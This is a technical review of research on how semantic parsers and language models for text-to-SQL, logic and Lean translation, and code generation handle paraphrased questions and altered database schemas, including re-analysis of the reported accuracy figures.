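No parser was consistently the most robust. TranX came first on JOBS and Coarse2Fine on GeoQuery. On ATIS, Coarse2Fine answered more perturbed questions correctly than the other two parsers, but all three robust accuracies were within two points of one another. Coarse2Fine's lead on ATIS came from its higher accuracy on the original questions.

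Pooling the test questions makes the parsers look more robust than weighting each kind of change equally would. Word substitution, a milder change than reordering, yields far more valid test questions and so dominates the pooled average. With equal weights, Coarse2Fine's accuracy on perturbed GeoQuery questions is 69.4% instead of 78.0%.

On JOBS, TranX has the lowest standard accuracy and the highest perturbed accuracy. Huang and colleagues use its lead over Coarse2Fine on perturbed questions to argue that a more accurate parser need not do better on them. The claim may well be right, but this is weak support for it, because the pooled standard accuracy counts an original question again for every perturbed version made from it. On the plain test set of 140 questions, TranX was ahead of Coarse2Fine, at 87.1% to 83.6%. Seq2Seq tied with TranX on that test set but fell behind under perturbation,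 so those two parsers differ in robustness despite equal accuracy on the original questions.

### What the trained parsers got wrong

Huang and colleagues give six examples that all three parsers got wrong. One of them only replaces "is" with "are" in the question "what is the capital of the state with the largest population density". Coarse2Fine responded with an expression for the state instead of its capital, and the other two parsers produced longer expressions that were also wrong.

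Some of the other examples reflect the scoring more than the parsers. In one, a customer requests "the nonstop flight and fare" from Toronto to St. Petersburg, and the reworded question has an extra "from". The reference expression covers only the flights, so all three parsers were marked wrong for including the fare the customer had requested.

In another example, back-translation turned "list job using sql" into "what kind of work do you have with sql". Seq2Seq made a real error by treating SQL as an application instead of a programming language. Coarse2Fine and TranX gave the right conditions but wrote the one about SQL twice. Repeating a condition does not change which jobs satisfy it, but the scorer compared expressions as written and marked both outputs wrong. Both would presumably have counted as correct under execution accuracy. These few examples cannot show how common such cases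 are, but they suggest that the measured drops in accuracy partly reflect harmless differences in form.

### Codex without examples

Those parsers were trained only on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so it was reasonable to hope that a model trained on vast amounts of text and code would be less sensitive to wording. Zhuo and colleagues tested this with a 175-billion-parameter version of Codex. They asked it for SQL queries on 182 GeoQuery questions and 315 Scholar questions, and perturbed the questions in seven ways, ranging from typos to complete rewrites.

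In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no worked examples, Codex correctly answered 104 of 182 original GeoQuery questions (57.14%), 98 when the questions contained typos (53.85%) and 58 when they were rewritten (31.87%).

The loss from typos is small enough that it may be noise. If Codex lost exactly six correct answers and gained none, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, but if it lost twenty and gained fourteen, chance could easily explain the same net loss of six. Rewriting the questions clearly reduced accuracy. Codex must have lost at least 46 of the 104 questions it had got right, so its robust accuracy under rewriting is at most 56%.

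Rewriting should hurt more than typos because it can remove every word that links the question to the database. "Which state do the fewest people live in" never mentions population, so the model has to work out which column the question is about and that "fewest" calls for a minimum. A typo damages a word but leaves the rest of the question to identify it. The column name is still recognizable in "what state has the smallest populaton", and misspellings are common in the text on which large models train. The trained parsers showed a similar pattern, coping much better with a stray function word than with a back-translated sentence.

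Part of the drop may also come from the test questions. Freer rewording is more likely to change a question's meaning slightly, and a parser can lose execution accuracy over details such as whether to return a river's name alone or its name and length. Experts chose each rewritten question from a machine-ranked shortlist of ten, but some shortlists may not have contained a good one.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of the trained parsers. Coarse2Fine started from about 87% on GeoQuery, against 57% for Codex, but it was trained on 600 questions from the same benchmark, produced a different formal language, and was scored differently. In both studies, thorough rewording removed a large part of the models' original accuracy.

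### Codex with five to fifty examples

Zhuo and colleagues then added in-context examples, which were unperturbed in their ordinary prompts. The first four rows below show the results for GeoQuery, with perturbed and robust accuracy averaged over the kinds of perturbation. The last row is standard accuracy multiplied by reported robust accuracy.

| | 5 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy ($A$) | 66.48% | 84.62% |
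| Perturbed accuracy ($P$) | 53.38% | 66.58% |
| Gap ($A - P$) | 13.10 points | 18.04 points |
| Reported robust accuracy ($R$) | 75.67% | 83.22% |
| $A \cdot R$ | 50.31% | 70.42% |

Increasing the number of examples from five to fifty raised Codex's accuracy by 18 points on the original questions and 13 points on the perturbed ones, so the gap between the two grew. With fifty examples, Codex did only about as well on perturbed questions as it had on the originals with five.

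The wider gap and the higher robust accuracy could occur together, although the first might look like a loss of robustness and the second looks like a gain. Perturbed accuracy is $P = A \cdot R + (1-A) \cdot G$, where $G$ is the share of initially wrong answers that perturbation turns right. At five examples, $A \cdot R$ accounts for 50.31 points of the perturbed accuracy. The remaining 3.07 points must come from the 33.52% of questions that Codex initially got wrong, so $G$ was about 9%.

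Now suppose fifty examples had raised standard accuracy to 84.62% and changed neither $R$ nor $G$. The gap would have been

$$0.8462 \times (1 - 0.7567 + 0.0917) - 0.0917 \approx 0.192,$$

or 19.2 points. The actual gap was 18.0 points, slightly less than the rise in accuracy would produce by itself. The widening of the gap is therefore no evidence that the additional examples made Codex more sensitive to wording. There were simply more correct answers to lose.

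The published numbers on whether the examples made Codex more robust are inconsistent. By the same identity, perturbed accuracy cannot be lower than $A \cdot R$, but with fifty examples, $A \cdot R$ is 70.42% and the reported perturbed accuracy is 66.58%. For both figures to be correct, $G$ would have to be about −25%, which is impossible for a share of questions.

Averaging does not explain the conflict. If one standard accuracy applies to every kind of perturbation, the bound holds for each kind and therefore for their plain average. The GeoQuery averages break the bound at every setting with ten or more examples. The five-example average satisfies it but could still be wrong.

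Given standard and perturbed accuracy, robust accuracy cannot exceed $P/A$, which is 80.3% with five examples and 78.7% with fifty. The reported 83.22% for fifty examples is therefore at least 4.5 points too high if the other two figures are right. If the five-example figures are correct and $G$ stayed at 9%, robust accuracy with fifty examples would be about 77.0%, an increase of little more than one point instead of the reported seven and a half. It could also have fallen. The table is good evidence that more examples improved accuracy on reworded questions, but it provides very little evidence that correct answers became much more likely to stay correct after rewording.

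Codex is now obsolete, but *Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Language Models Trained on Code* (Shin and Van Durme, 2022) showed that it could write formal languages other than SQL. The paper tested it on two sets of requests, each with its own specialised notation. Codex did as well when it had to write the notation directly as when it did not, unlike GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained mainly on ordinary text. The paper did not perturb the requests, though.

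### Later models and other formal languages

Later work on logic and mathematics has tested rewording directly. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) used GPT-4 to translate reasoning problems into logical forms and a conventional solver to work through them. The researchers reworded each problem by hand with at most two changes, such as a synonym, a pronoun in place of a name, or a switch between active and passive sentences, and accuracy still fell clearly. These small manual changes are less likely to alter a problem's meaning than the automatic ones in the study of trained parsers, so flawed test items are a less likely explanation for the drop.

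Autoformalization is the translation of ordinary mathematical English into a language such as Lean or Isabelle, in which a computer can check proofs. Moore and Shah (2025) found in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* that rewording often improved the results. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet translated undergraduate theorems into Lean, 37.5% of its first attempts compiled with the original wording and 47.2% with a reworded version. On the same theorems, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 9.7% to 7.0% with rewording.

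The improvement may come from how Moore and Shah produced the new wording. They had a model translate the reference theorem from the formal language into English, rather than reword the original English statements, and a description made that way may well follow the formal version more closely than a textbook does. Their two measures are also indirect, because code that compiles can state the wrong theorem and BLEU rewards overlap with the reference text. The results show that wording affects these models' output, but they do not measure how often a correct translation becomes incorrect.

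Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026), in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, controlled the wording more tightly. They wrote 60 fixed rules that each make one kind of change, such as replacing "if … then" with "whenever", and leave the formulas unchanged. They applied the rules to theorems from ProofNet# (undergraduate mathematics) and miniF2F (olympiad problems). They then gave the original and reworded versions of each theorem to four OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4, and three smaller open models. Repeating an identical request to the OpenAI models gave identical output in all 50 trials per model, so random sampling is unlikely to explain the differences in output between the two versions.

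Their main result is that only 19–56% of the paired outputs were equivalent, but this cannot be right under their definition. They count a pair as not equivalent if either output fails to compile. For the OpenAI models, both outputs compiled in only 7–21% of pairs, so at most 21% of those pairs could have been equivalent.

Rewording the ProofNet# statements changed which ones o4-mini's output compiled for, though the overall rate barely moved, from 12.3% to 12.0%. Of the 324 pairs, about 40 had output that compiled for the original statement, and only 22 of those also compiled for the reworded one. Roughly 18 therefore stopped compiling, while about 17 others started to. This means o4-mini kept 55% of its compiling outputs on ProofNet#, while GPT-5.4 kept about 83% there and 92% on miniF2F.

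When both versions did compile, their structures were nearly always close to identical. Many of the failures on ProofNet# involved names that do not exist in Lean's mathematical library, such as `SimpleGroup` where the library has `IsSimpleGroup`. Feng and colleagues conclude that rewording mainly makes models fail to write valid code, rather than misunderstand the theorem. This seems sound for the pairs that compiled, but they were a small minority, and an output that does not compile does not show whether the model understood the statement.

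A semantic parser can respond consistently to reworded inputs and still be wrong, as a small test in *LTLGuard* (2026) illustrates. The test used compact language models to translate requirements into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The rewordings in one group all mean that every message is eventually delivered, or $\mathbf{G}(\textit{message} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{delivered})$. The basic version of the system scored 2/3 for consistency on this group, but its robust accuracy would be zero because all its translations were wrong.

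Tests from 2026 on more practical formats show that newer models are still sensitive to how people phrase requests. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) covers AI agents that turn a request into calls to software tools. Their average success rate fell from 97.9% on clean inputs to 77.3% when the benchmark altered the user's request, which is a large drop if the alterations kept the meaning.

*How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested how well models convert network operators' requests into structured service targets. The researchers made three rewordings of each of 716 requests and tested models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families with four kinds of prompt. Rewording lowered the F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the output, in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. Worked examples in the prompt helped more than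 they had with Codex. With examples, the Qwen3.5 models and the larger Gemma model lost at most 2.5 points of F1.

Some of the requests in that study were invalid, and a good translator should reject them. Rewording lowered the rejection rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points, and examples reduced this drop without eliminating it. The researchers considered the drop more serious than the loss of F1 on valid requests. The studies of Coarse2Fine and Codex measured only accuracy on answerable questions, so they could not have shown that a longer or differently phrased request can get a model to accept something it had refused in the short form.

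## Text-to-SQL under changed questions and databases

GeoQuery has a single database, so a parser can learn that database's vocabulary from the training questions. Spider's test databases don't appear in training, so the parser has to work out from the question and the schema which tables, columns and stored values the query needs. This step is called schema linking, and many of the failures in text-to-SQL robustness tests happen there.

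### Matching questions to databases

One Spider question asks "How many dog pets are raised by female students?" The correct query contains these conditions:

```sql
WHERE student.sex = 'F' AND pet.pettype = 'dog'
```

A program can find some of the links by comparing strings. "Students" and "pets" resemble table names, and "dog" is a value stored in the column `pettype`. "Female" resembles nothing in the database, so the parser must infer that it corresponds to `F` in the column `sex`.

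The leading parsers of around 2020 relied heavily on string matching. Many marked the words in a question that matched a table or column name. Some also searched the stored data for words from the question and wrote any matching value next to its column's name in the model's input, as in `pettype (dog)`. Such a match gives the parser both the right column and the exact spelling of the value.

Spider suited this method unusually well because its question writers, who knew SQL and could see the databases, often used the names of the columns they wanted. Someone who has never seen the schema may well ask about a "nation" when the column is called `country`.

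### Replacing the matching words

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, tested how much parsers depended on questions sharing words with the database. Four computer science graduate students went through Spider's questions and replaced words for tables, columns and (rarely) stored values with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country" and "number of people" for "population". They chose the synonyms separately for each subject area, since "flight code" can stand for "flight number" but "code" does not generally mean "number". They left "id", "age", "name" and "year" alone because these are already the standard words. The databases and the structure of the reference queries did not change.

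The resulting benchmark, Spider-Syn, has 1,034 development questions, of which 873 differ from the originals. Four parsers trained on the ordinary Spider questions had the following exact-match accuracies:

| Parser | Spider | Spider-Syn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 points |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 points |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 points |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 points |

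BERT is a language model pretrained on ordinary text, which may explain why the last parser coped better with synonyms. Even its measured drop in accuracy understates the effect of the synonyms, because 161 questions are the same in both sets. If it answered those the same way both times, its accuracy on the altered questions fell by about 25 points.

The errors were mostly in the choice of columns, and the parser still got the general form of the query roughly right. Gan and colleagues used F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, to score each clause of the queries that RAT-SQL with BERT produced. The score for the `SELECT` clause, which lists the columns to return, fell from 0.91 to 0.70, and the score for `GROUP BY` fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The score for combining conditions with `AND` and `OR` barely changed, from 0.979 to 0.977.

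In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the synonyms as alternative names for the tables and columns, and the same parser's accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6% with no further training. This is a best case for the remedy, because the supplied names included the synonyms used in the test, but it shows that much of the loss came from the missing overlap.

Gan and colleagues also ran two search-based attacks on this parser. One used BERT to propose replacement words that fitted the sentence, and lowered accuracy to 48.8%, almost the same as on the hand-picked synonyms. The other used a fixed list of similar words and lowered accuracy to 38.0%, but some of its questions made little sense. For example, it changed "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" to "Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW?", which few people could answer.

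### Seventeen kinds of change

Synonyms are only one reason a question may not match a database. Chang and colleagues built 17 test sets from Spider's development questions to test these causes separately. The sets contain about 15,000 pairs of original and changed items. Three sets change the database, nine reword the question, and five change the question's meaning along with its reference query.

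The most accurate parser in their tests was PICARD, an existing model trained on Spider. It combines T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, with a search for stored values that match the question and a check that rules out invalid SQL as the model writes. Its execution accuracy before and after each change, and its robust accuracy, were as follows:

| Change | Example | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
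|---|---|---|---|
| **Database** | | | |
| Column renamed with synonym | `country` → `nation` | 73.0 → 56.5% | 74.6% |
| Column name abbreviated | `ranking_points` → `rank_pts` | 74.9 → 64.7% | 83.0% |
| Content stored differently | `age` → `birthyear` | 88.7 → 43.7% | 49.3% |
| **Question** | | | |
| Synonym for an SQL operation | "the highest number of" → "the most" | 72.6 → 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Operation implied by phrasing | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 85.0 → 82.7% | 96.2% |
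| Synonym for a column | "whose hometown is" → "born in" | 71.0 → 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Column implied by phrasing | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 86.9 → 64.9% | 73.0% |
| Column implied by an attribute | "the greatest number of years" → "the longest" | 58.8 → 56.3% | 82.9% |
| Column implied by a value | "cats as pets" → "cats" | 82.9 → 69.4% | 81.7% |
| Synonym for a value | "USA" → "US" | 72.5 → 53.0% | 69.2% |
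| Several of these at once | "number of pets owned by students who are older than 20" → "how many pets are owned by students over 20" | 74.4 → 57.1% | 72.8% |
| Other rewording | "what is" → "show me your data on" | 79.6 → 78.3% | 96.1% |
| **Meaning** | | | |
| Comparison | "more than one" → "at least one" | 68.0 → 68.0% | 89.3% |
| Sort order | "oldest to youngest" → "youngest to oldest" | 79.2 → 74.5% | 92.1% |
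| Number not stored in the data | "3 youngest" → "5 youngest" | 83.2 → 77.1% | 92.7% |
| Stored text | "France" → "Netherlands" | 64.7 → 65.1% | 94.1% |
| Stored number | "more than 150" → "more than 145" | 86.3 → 85.1% | 98.3% |

PICARD's overall fall in accuracy, from 76.6% to 65.9%, is an unweighted average over the 17 sets, so a set of 119 questions counts as much as one of 2,853. Weighting every question equally gives a similar fall, from 75.9% to 65.4%.

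PICARD lost only 1.3 points on the "other rewording" set, which rephrases the sentence but keeps the words that refer to columns, values and operations. It lost 19.5 points when a synonym replaced a value. The small parsers trained on GeoQuery lost about 40 points or more when someone reordered a question, so PICARD seems to have had much less trouble with sentence structure. It still depended on a few words, and it lost similar amounts when a synonym replaced the column's name in the database (16.5 points) or in the question (13.8 points).

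Accuracy sometimes changes little even when many individual answers switch between right and wrong. On the set that implies a column through an attribute, PICARD's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. Its robust accuracy of 82.9% means that it lost 12 of the 70 questions it had answered correctly, but it also gained 9 that it had got wrong. In the comparison set, it lost 13 questions and gained 13, so its accuracy did not change.

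### Small changes that alter the meaning

The last five sets test for the opposite fault, which is failing to change the query when a change in the question changes the correct answer. A parser that ignores small differences in wording will look very robust to paraphrases, but it will also give the same query for "more than one car maker" and "at least one car maker".

PICARD mostly did so, with an average fall from 76.3% to 74.0%. Its worst result was on numbers that specify how many rows to return. It correctly translated a request for the "3 youngest winners" in a tennis database, but when the question asked for the 8 youngest, it looked for winners whose age was 8. The correct query needs only a different limit:

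```sql
ORDER BY winner_age LIMIT 8
```

The comparison set may contain some faulty questions. The published list of replacement phrases pairs `>=` with "at most" and `<=` with "at least", which is backwards, although the worked example is correct. If the mistake is also in the data, a parser that answered those questions correctly would have been marked wrong. The set has only 178 questions, so this could not change the overall result much.

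### The same data in another form

PICARD's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 43.7% when Chang and colleagues changed how a database represented its contents. They replaced a person's age with a year of birth, split a full name into first and last names, or turned a text column into several yes-or-no columns. The questions stayed the same and remained answerable.

The dog question shows why matching on names and values fails here. In the original database, the word "dog" appears as a stored value, so a string search finds it under `pettype`. In the changed database, `pettype` has given way to the columns `is_dog` and `is_cat`, which hold only true and false. A search of the stored values for "dog" now finds nothing. The correct condition and PICARD's attempt were:

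```sql
WHERE Pets.is_dog = True    -- correct
WHERE Pets.is_dog = 'D'     -- PICARD
```

PICARD found the right column, whose name still contains the word, but did not work out what a yes-or-no column holds.

Replacing an age column with a birth year column is also difficult because the query must then sort in the opposite direction. The youngest singer has the lowest age but the latest birth year. PICARD kept sorting by `age` after `birthyear` had replaced it. On a similar question about the youngest pet, it correctly sorted by `pet_birthyear` in descending order, so it could make this change, but not consistently.

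This set contains 382 items. PICARD answered 339 (88.7%) correctly before the change and 167 (43.7%) afterwards, and its robust accuracy implies that all 167 were among the original 339. RAT-SQL and T5-3B without PICARD's additions did worse, falling from 79.8% to 12.0% and from 78.3% to 36.4% respectively. Codex, which was given Spider examples only in its prompt, scored 51.6% after the change.

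### Decoders and value matching

Chang and colleagues also compared parsers that differ in one component. The first comparison concerns the decoder, the part of a parser that writes the query. GraPPa's decoder works top-down, choosing the overall structure first and filling in the columns later. SmBoP reads its input the same way, but its decoder works bottom-up, combining pieces such as columns and values into larger expressions.

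The comparison uses exact match because GraPPa does not predict values. SmBoP scored 45.8% after database changes, against 36.0% for GraPPa, but GraPPa scored slightly higher after question changes, at 57.3% against 56.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that SmBoP's bottom-up decoder learns a closer alignment between questions and databases, while GraPPa's top-down decoder handles rewritten sentences better. They propose combining the two decoders.

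The detailed results make this look doubtful, because each general claim about decoders rests mainly on one test set. SmBoP's advantage on changed databases comes almost entirely from the set where the content takes another form, on which it scored 34.0% to GraPPa's 5.2%. When a synonym replaced the column name, both scored 49.4%, though a decoder with better alignment ought to help there too. GraPPa has a small lead on changed questions, but SmBoP would be ahead without the value-synonym set.

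The evidence on value matching, which Chang and colleagues call entity linking, is more convincing. They compared T5-3B with and without this step, which finds stored values that match the question. It raised robust accuracy from 68.7% to 78.1% on questions that imply a column through its value, such as "cats" for "cats as pets", and from 52.5% to 63.7% on value synonyms. It probably helps with synonyms because even an imperfect match can show how the database writes a value, and a query for `US` returns nothing if the database stores `USA`.

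The same step lowered robust accuracy from 89.1% to 83.1% on columns implied by an attribute and from 74.5% to 71.9% on columns implied by phrasing. On value synonyms, robust accuracy measured by exact match also slipped, from 67.2% to 66.2%. Exact match ignores values, so the benefit on value synonyms must have come from writing values correctly, not from choosing better columns. Chang and colleagues think the model learned to rely on string matches to find columns and did worse when the match failed.

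### Different queries with the same result

When a question is reworded, a parser may write a query that has a different structure but returns the same result, like the two queries for the state with the smallest population. Exact match counts this as an error, even though the difference doesn't matter to a user who only wants the answer.

PICARD's results suggest that this happens fairly often. When synonyms replaced the words for SQL operations, its exact-match accuracy fell by 11.5 points, from 70.2% to 58.7%, but its execution accuracy fell by only 6.3 points. Of the 953 questions, 23 more were correct by execution than by exact match before the change, and 72 more were afterwards. Some of the additional queries may have returned the right result by chance, but others were probably correct queries written in a different form.

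Spider-Syn reports only exact-match scores, so its drops of 21 to 29 points may include some queries that would have returned the right data. The clause scores make it unlikely that such queries explain most of the loss, because a query that selects the wrong column will usually return the wrong data.

### Paraphrases written from the query

Rewording a question can make its references to the schema less clear and change its grammar, so it is hard to tell which change caused a model to fail. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, tried to reword questions while keeping these references clear. They gave a language model the schema and the reference query and asked it to write ten questions that the query would answer. Since the model could see the table and column names, its questions should refer to them clearly.

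They did this for 1,000 Spider queries, which gave 10,000 questions. The same model then translated its own questions back into SQL. Execution accuracy fell for all four models:

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 points |

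Each model answered a different set of questions, so the table does not show which is most robust. The smallest Llama model may have done badly because it wrote poor paraphrases, could not handle good ones, or both.

Safarzadeh and colleagues conclude that models are sensitive to wording even when schema linking is easy, because wrong or missing tables and columns were less of a problem with the paraphrases, after adjusting for how often such differences occur in correct queries. But some paraphrases also lost information. One original question asked for each continent's id, name and number of countries. The paraphrase was "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A model that returned only names and counts would have given a sensible answer but failed on execution accuracy because the id was missing.

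The researchers mostly checked the paraphrases with a program that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. They counted a paraphrase as faithful if it scored above 0.6, and over 98% did. A paraphrase that leaves out a column may easily still score that high, so part of the ten-point drop probably reflects incomplete questions.

The drop also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B lost 27.9 points on Spider queries that sort their results and 5.2 points on those that do not. On BIRD, a newer benchmark with larger databases, paraphrasing changed its accuracy from 59.5% to 59.7% on queries that use a single table, from 56.5% to 52.1% on those with one join, and from 43.4% to 45.2% on those with two joins. Paraphrasing made no clear difference on FIBEN, a financial benchmark whose queries average four joins. Questions written from the reference query can be clearer than vague originals,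 which would offset some of the harm from unfamiliar wording. The mathematical statements that Moore and Shah generated from formal theorems may have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the same reason.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o-mini's success often depended on how the question was paraphrased. Paraphrases led to a correct query 67.1% of the time on average, but at least one of the ten paraphrases worked for 84.6% of the queries. So at least 17.5% of the queries had some paraphrases that worked and some that failed. Sampling explains part of this, since making ten attempts at the original wording also raised the score from 76.0% to 81.3%.

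### Changing the tables

Renaming a column does not change a database's structure, but companies also add, split and merge tables. *EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) simulated such changes on BIRD, whose databases average 7.3 tables and 72.5 columns. It kept the questions fixed while adding, removing, renaming, splitting or merging columns and tables, and updated the reference queries where necessary. OpenAI language models proposed many of the changes. About 30% of the split and merged tables they produced were low quality, so annotators spent around 175 hours checking and correcting those items in the test data.

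The study covered four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, trained on BIRD, and 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received no such training. The table shows execution accuracy for Code Llama, one of the open models, before any training on changed schemas, and for GPT-4:

| Change | Questions | Code Llama | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58% | 47% |
| Columns added | 846 | 57% | 46% |
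| Columns removed | 1,076 | 59% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 947 | 54% | 45% |
| Columns split | 37 | 41% | 46% |
| Columns merged | 44 | 70% | 68% |
| Tables added | 1,014 | 40% | 48% |
| Tables renamed | 1,063 | 56% | 47% |
| Tables split | 824 | 38% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 569 | 43% | 45% |

The rows contain different questions, so the change is not the only cause of differences between them. Both models score more than ten points higher with merged columns, presumably because the 44 questions in that row are easier. The result for split columns is based on 37 questions and is similarly hard to interpret. The table excludes questions made unanswerable by removing a column or table that the query needs.

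Code Llama's score fell 18 points when the schema contained extra tables because it had been trained only on the tables that each query needed. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way tended to join every table they were given, even those irrelevant to the question. The F1 score for choosing the right tables fell from 89.8 to 57.9 for Code Llama but only from 89.0 to 85.8 for GPT-4. When the researchers included irrelevant tables in Code Llama's training, its score on schemas with extra tables recovered to 88.0.

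This is another shortcut that worked on the benchmark. Spider's wording let parsers find columns by matching names, and Zhang and colleagues' training prompts let Code Llama pick the right tables by using all of them. Using every table would have caused errors right away on a database in use, where most tables are irrelevant to any given question.

GPT-4 looks very stable in the table, but its scores may understate its accuracy. On random samples of 200 questions, human judges accepted 62% of its queries on the original schemas, while its execution accuracy was 47%. For Code Llama the difference was smaller, 65% against 58%. Training on BIRD probably taught Code Llama which columns the reference queries return, while GPT-4 had to guess.

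Human judges also accepted fewer of GPT-4's queries after changes to the tables: 56% with added tables, 57% with split tables and 55% with merged tables. With 200 questions in each sample, these drops of five to seven points could well be due to chance, but Code Llama's drop from 65% to 46% with added tables is too large to be due to chance.

Renaming columns hurt these models much less than it hurt PICARD, which had lost 16.5 points. But Chang and colleagues kept only questions whose queries used a renamed column, while Zhang and colleagues renamed columns at random, so many of the new names were irrelevant to the answer. Better language models may also have helped, but these two results don't show how much.

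### Equivalent database designs

By May 2026, leading systems had reached 96.7% on Spider 2.0, up from 17.0% for an earlier agent built on o1-preview. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), who report the 96.7% figure in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, asked whether strong models would give the same answers if the same data were organised differently.

Ten database designs were derived from one description of a social media service, including its accounts, live streams and clips. All ten databases held the same information. Some designs put every type of account in one table, with a column for the account type, while others gave each type its own table. Lists such as video quality options could be stored in a single column or in a separate table. Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models then wrote a query for each of 15 questions on each design.

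The correct queries necessarily differ in structure. To count the streams of each host, a simplified query for a design with a separate table would be:

```sql
SELECT host_id, COUNT(*) FROM live_streams GROUP BY host_id
```

If live streams share a table with other live content, the query needs an extra condition:

```sql
SELECT host_id, COUNT(*) FROM live_content
WHERE type = 'LiveStream' GROUP BY host_id
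```

Comparing the text of these queries would therefore be pointless. Kanchinadam and colleagues compared their results instead, for every pair of designs, and repeated the test on a retail database with clearer questions and some newer models:

| Model family | Agreement, social media | Agreement, retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
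| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The social media test used Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the retail test included GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because both the questions and the models changed, the higher agreement on retail data does not show how much the models improved.

Agreement also differs from accuracy. Ten designs form 45 pairs. If a model answers a question correctly on nine designs and wrongly on the tenth, nine of the pairs disagree, so agreement is 80% although 90% of the queries are correct. If it answers correctly on seven and makes a different mistake on each of the other three, agreement falls to 47%. Low agreement therefore overstates how often the answers are wrong when most of them are right. However, a model that makes the same mistake on all ten designs has 100% agreement.

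Some disagreements were plain errors. On one design, live streams shared a table with other content, and Gemini left out the filter to separate them. Ordinary live content has no host, so the query returned an empty value as the top streamer, with 2,000 streams. On another design, a model was asked about all creators but joined to the table of streamers, which includes only some of them, so its query returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

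Other disagreements came from ambiguous questions. For example, it is unclear whether "How many clips were derived from each live stream?" includes streams without clips. One database design stored the links between clips and streams in a separate table, which contained only streams with at least one clip, and Claude counted the rows of that table. On another design, Claude started from the full table of streams and included those with zero clips. Both readings are reasonable, but a user would get a different list depending on a design decision they know nothing about.

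The study did not measure how often a model's answers differ when it is asked the same question twice on the same database design. The researchers instead compared each query with itself, which detects only queries that fail to run. DeepSeek wrote a correct query on one design and an incorrect one on another, even though the tables relevant to the question had the same structure in both. Some of the disagreement between designs is therefore ordinary inconsistency that would have occurred without any change to the database. Invalid SQL lowered the scores further. GPT-5 produced the most of it, and Claude produced none.

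A few choices made the test easier than real use. In the social media test, the researchers told models to return only identifying columns unless a question specified others, because the choice of columns otherwise varied too much to compare. They also ran each query on a single set of data, where two different queries can return the same result by chance.

Overall disagreement fell to about 10% when the prompt for the retail database included domain knowledge, namely the original description of its entities and an account of the design. So many of the earlier errors came from information that the schema alone did not make clear, such as which rows in a shared table represent which type of thing. All four models still had trouble with a question about which items of clothing could be paired with the most accessories. Their queries gave the same item of swimwear five accessories on one design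 and four on another.

### What older parsers and newer models find hard

PICARD's scores can't be compared directly with agreement rates for Claude or Gemini, but the models' errors can be. Parsers such as RAT-SQL and PICARD often failed because a familiar word was missing. They chose the wrong column when a question said "nation" instead of "country", or could not find a value because the database spelled it differently. The newer models seem to depend less on matching words. Most of the mistakes that Kanchinadam and colleagues describe concern what a table's rows represent rather than the names of its columns.

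Current models can still get exact spelling wrong. Some queries in the same study filtered on "clip" when the database stored "Clip", because the prompt contained the schema but no data. A model can't reliably infer the capital letter without seeing the data. Older parsers that searched the stored values had an advantage here, and a current model could get the same information by looking at the data before writing its query.

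Both generations of models had trouble when the same facts were represented differently. PICARD's failure with `is_dog` and Gemini's missing filter have a common source, since in each case the correct condition depended on what the stored values meant. A condition like `is_dog = 'D'` tends to produce an empty or obviously strange result, but a query that returns 1,480 of 2,843 creators runs without an error, and someone reading the list cannot easily tell that about half of them are missing.

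## Code generation from altered prompts

A model writing a single function often has only the prompt to work from, whereas a text-to-SQL model can look up tables and columns in a schema. The prompt gives the function's name and parameters, a docstring and sometimes the first few lines of code. In *ReCode*, Wang and colleagues altered each of these parts and counted how often nine models still wrote working Python. The models belong to the CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J families, date from 2021 and 2022, and have between 1 and 16 billion parameters.

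### From a prompt to a score

Each test alters the prompt for a HumanEval or MBPP problem. If the change affects the docstring or function name, the model writes the whole function. If it affects code, the prompt also includes the first half of the reference solution, and the model writes the rest. Having half the solution makes the task easier even before the prompt is altered. CodeGen-16B-mono, the most accurate of the nine models, solved 40.7% of MBPP problems from the docstring and 57.1% when it also had half the solution.

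The 28 kinds of change fall into four categories:

- Docstring (10 kinds): typos, random capitals, stray or missing spaces, synonyms, other tenses and word endings, and translation into German and back.
- Function name (6 kinds): a different naming style, typos, synonyms and similar edits, so that `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` or `finf_char_long`.
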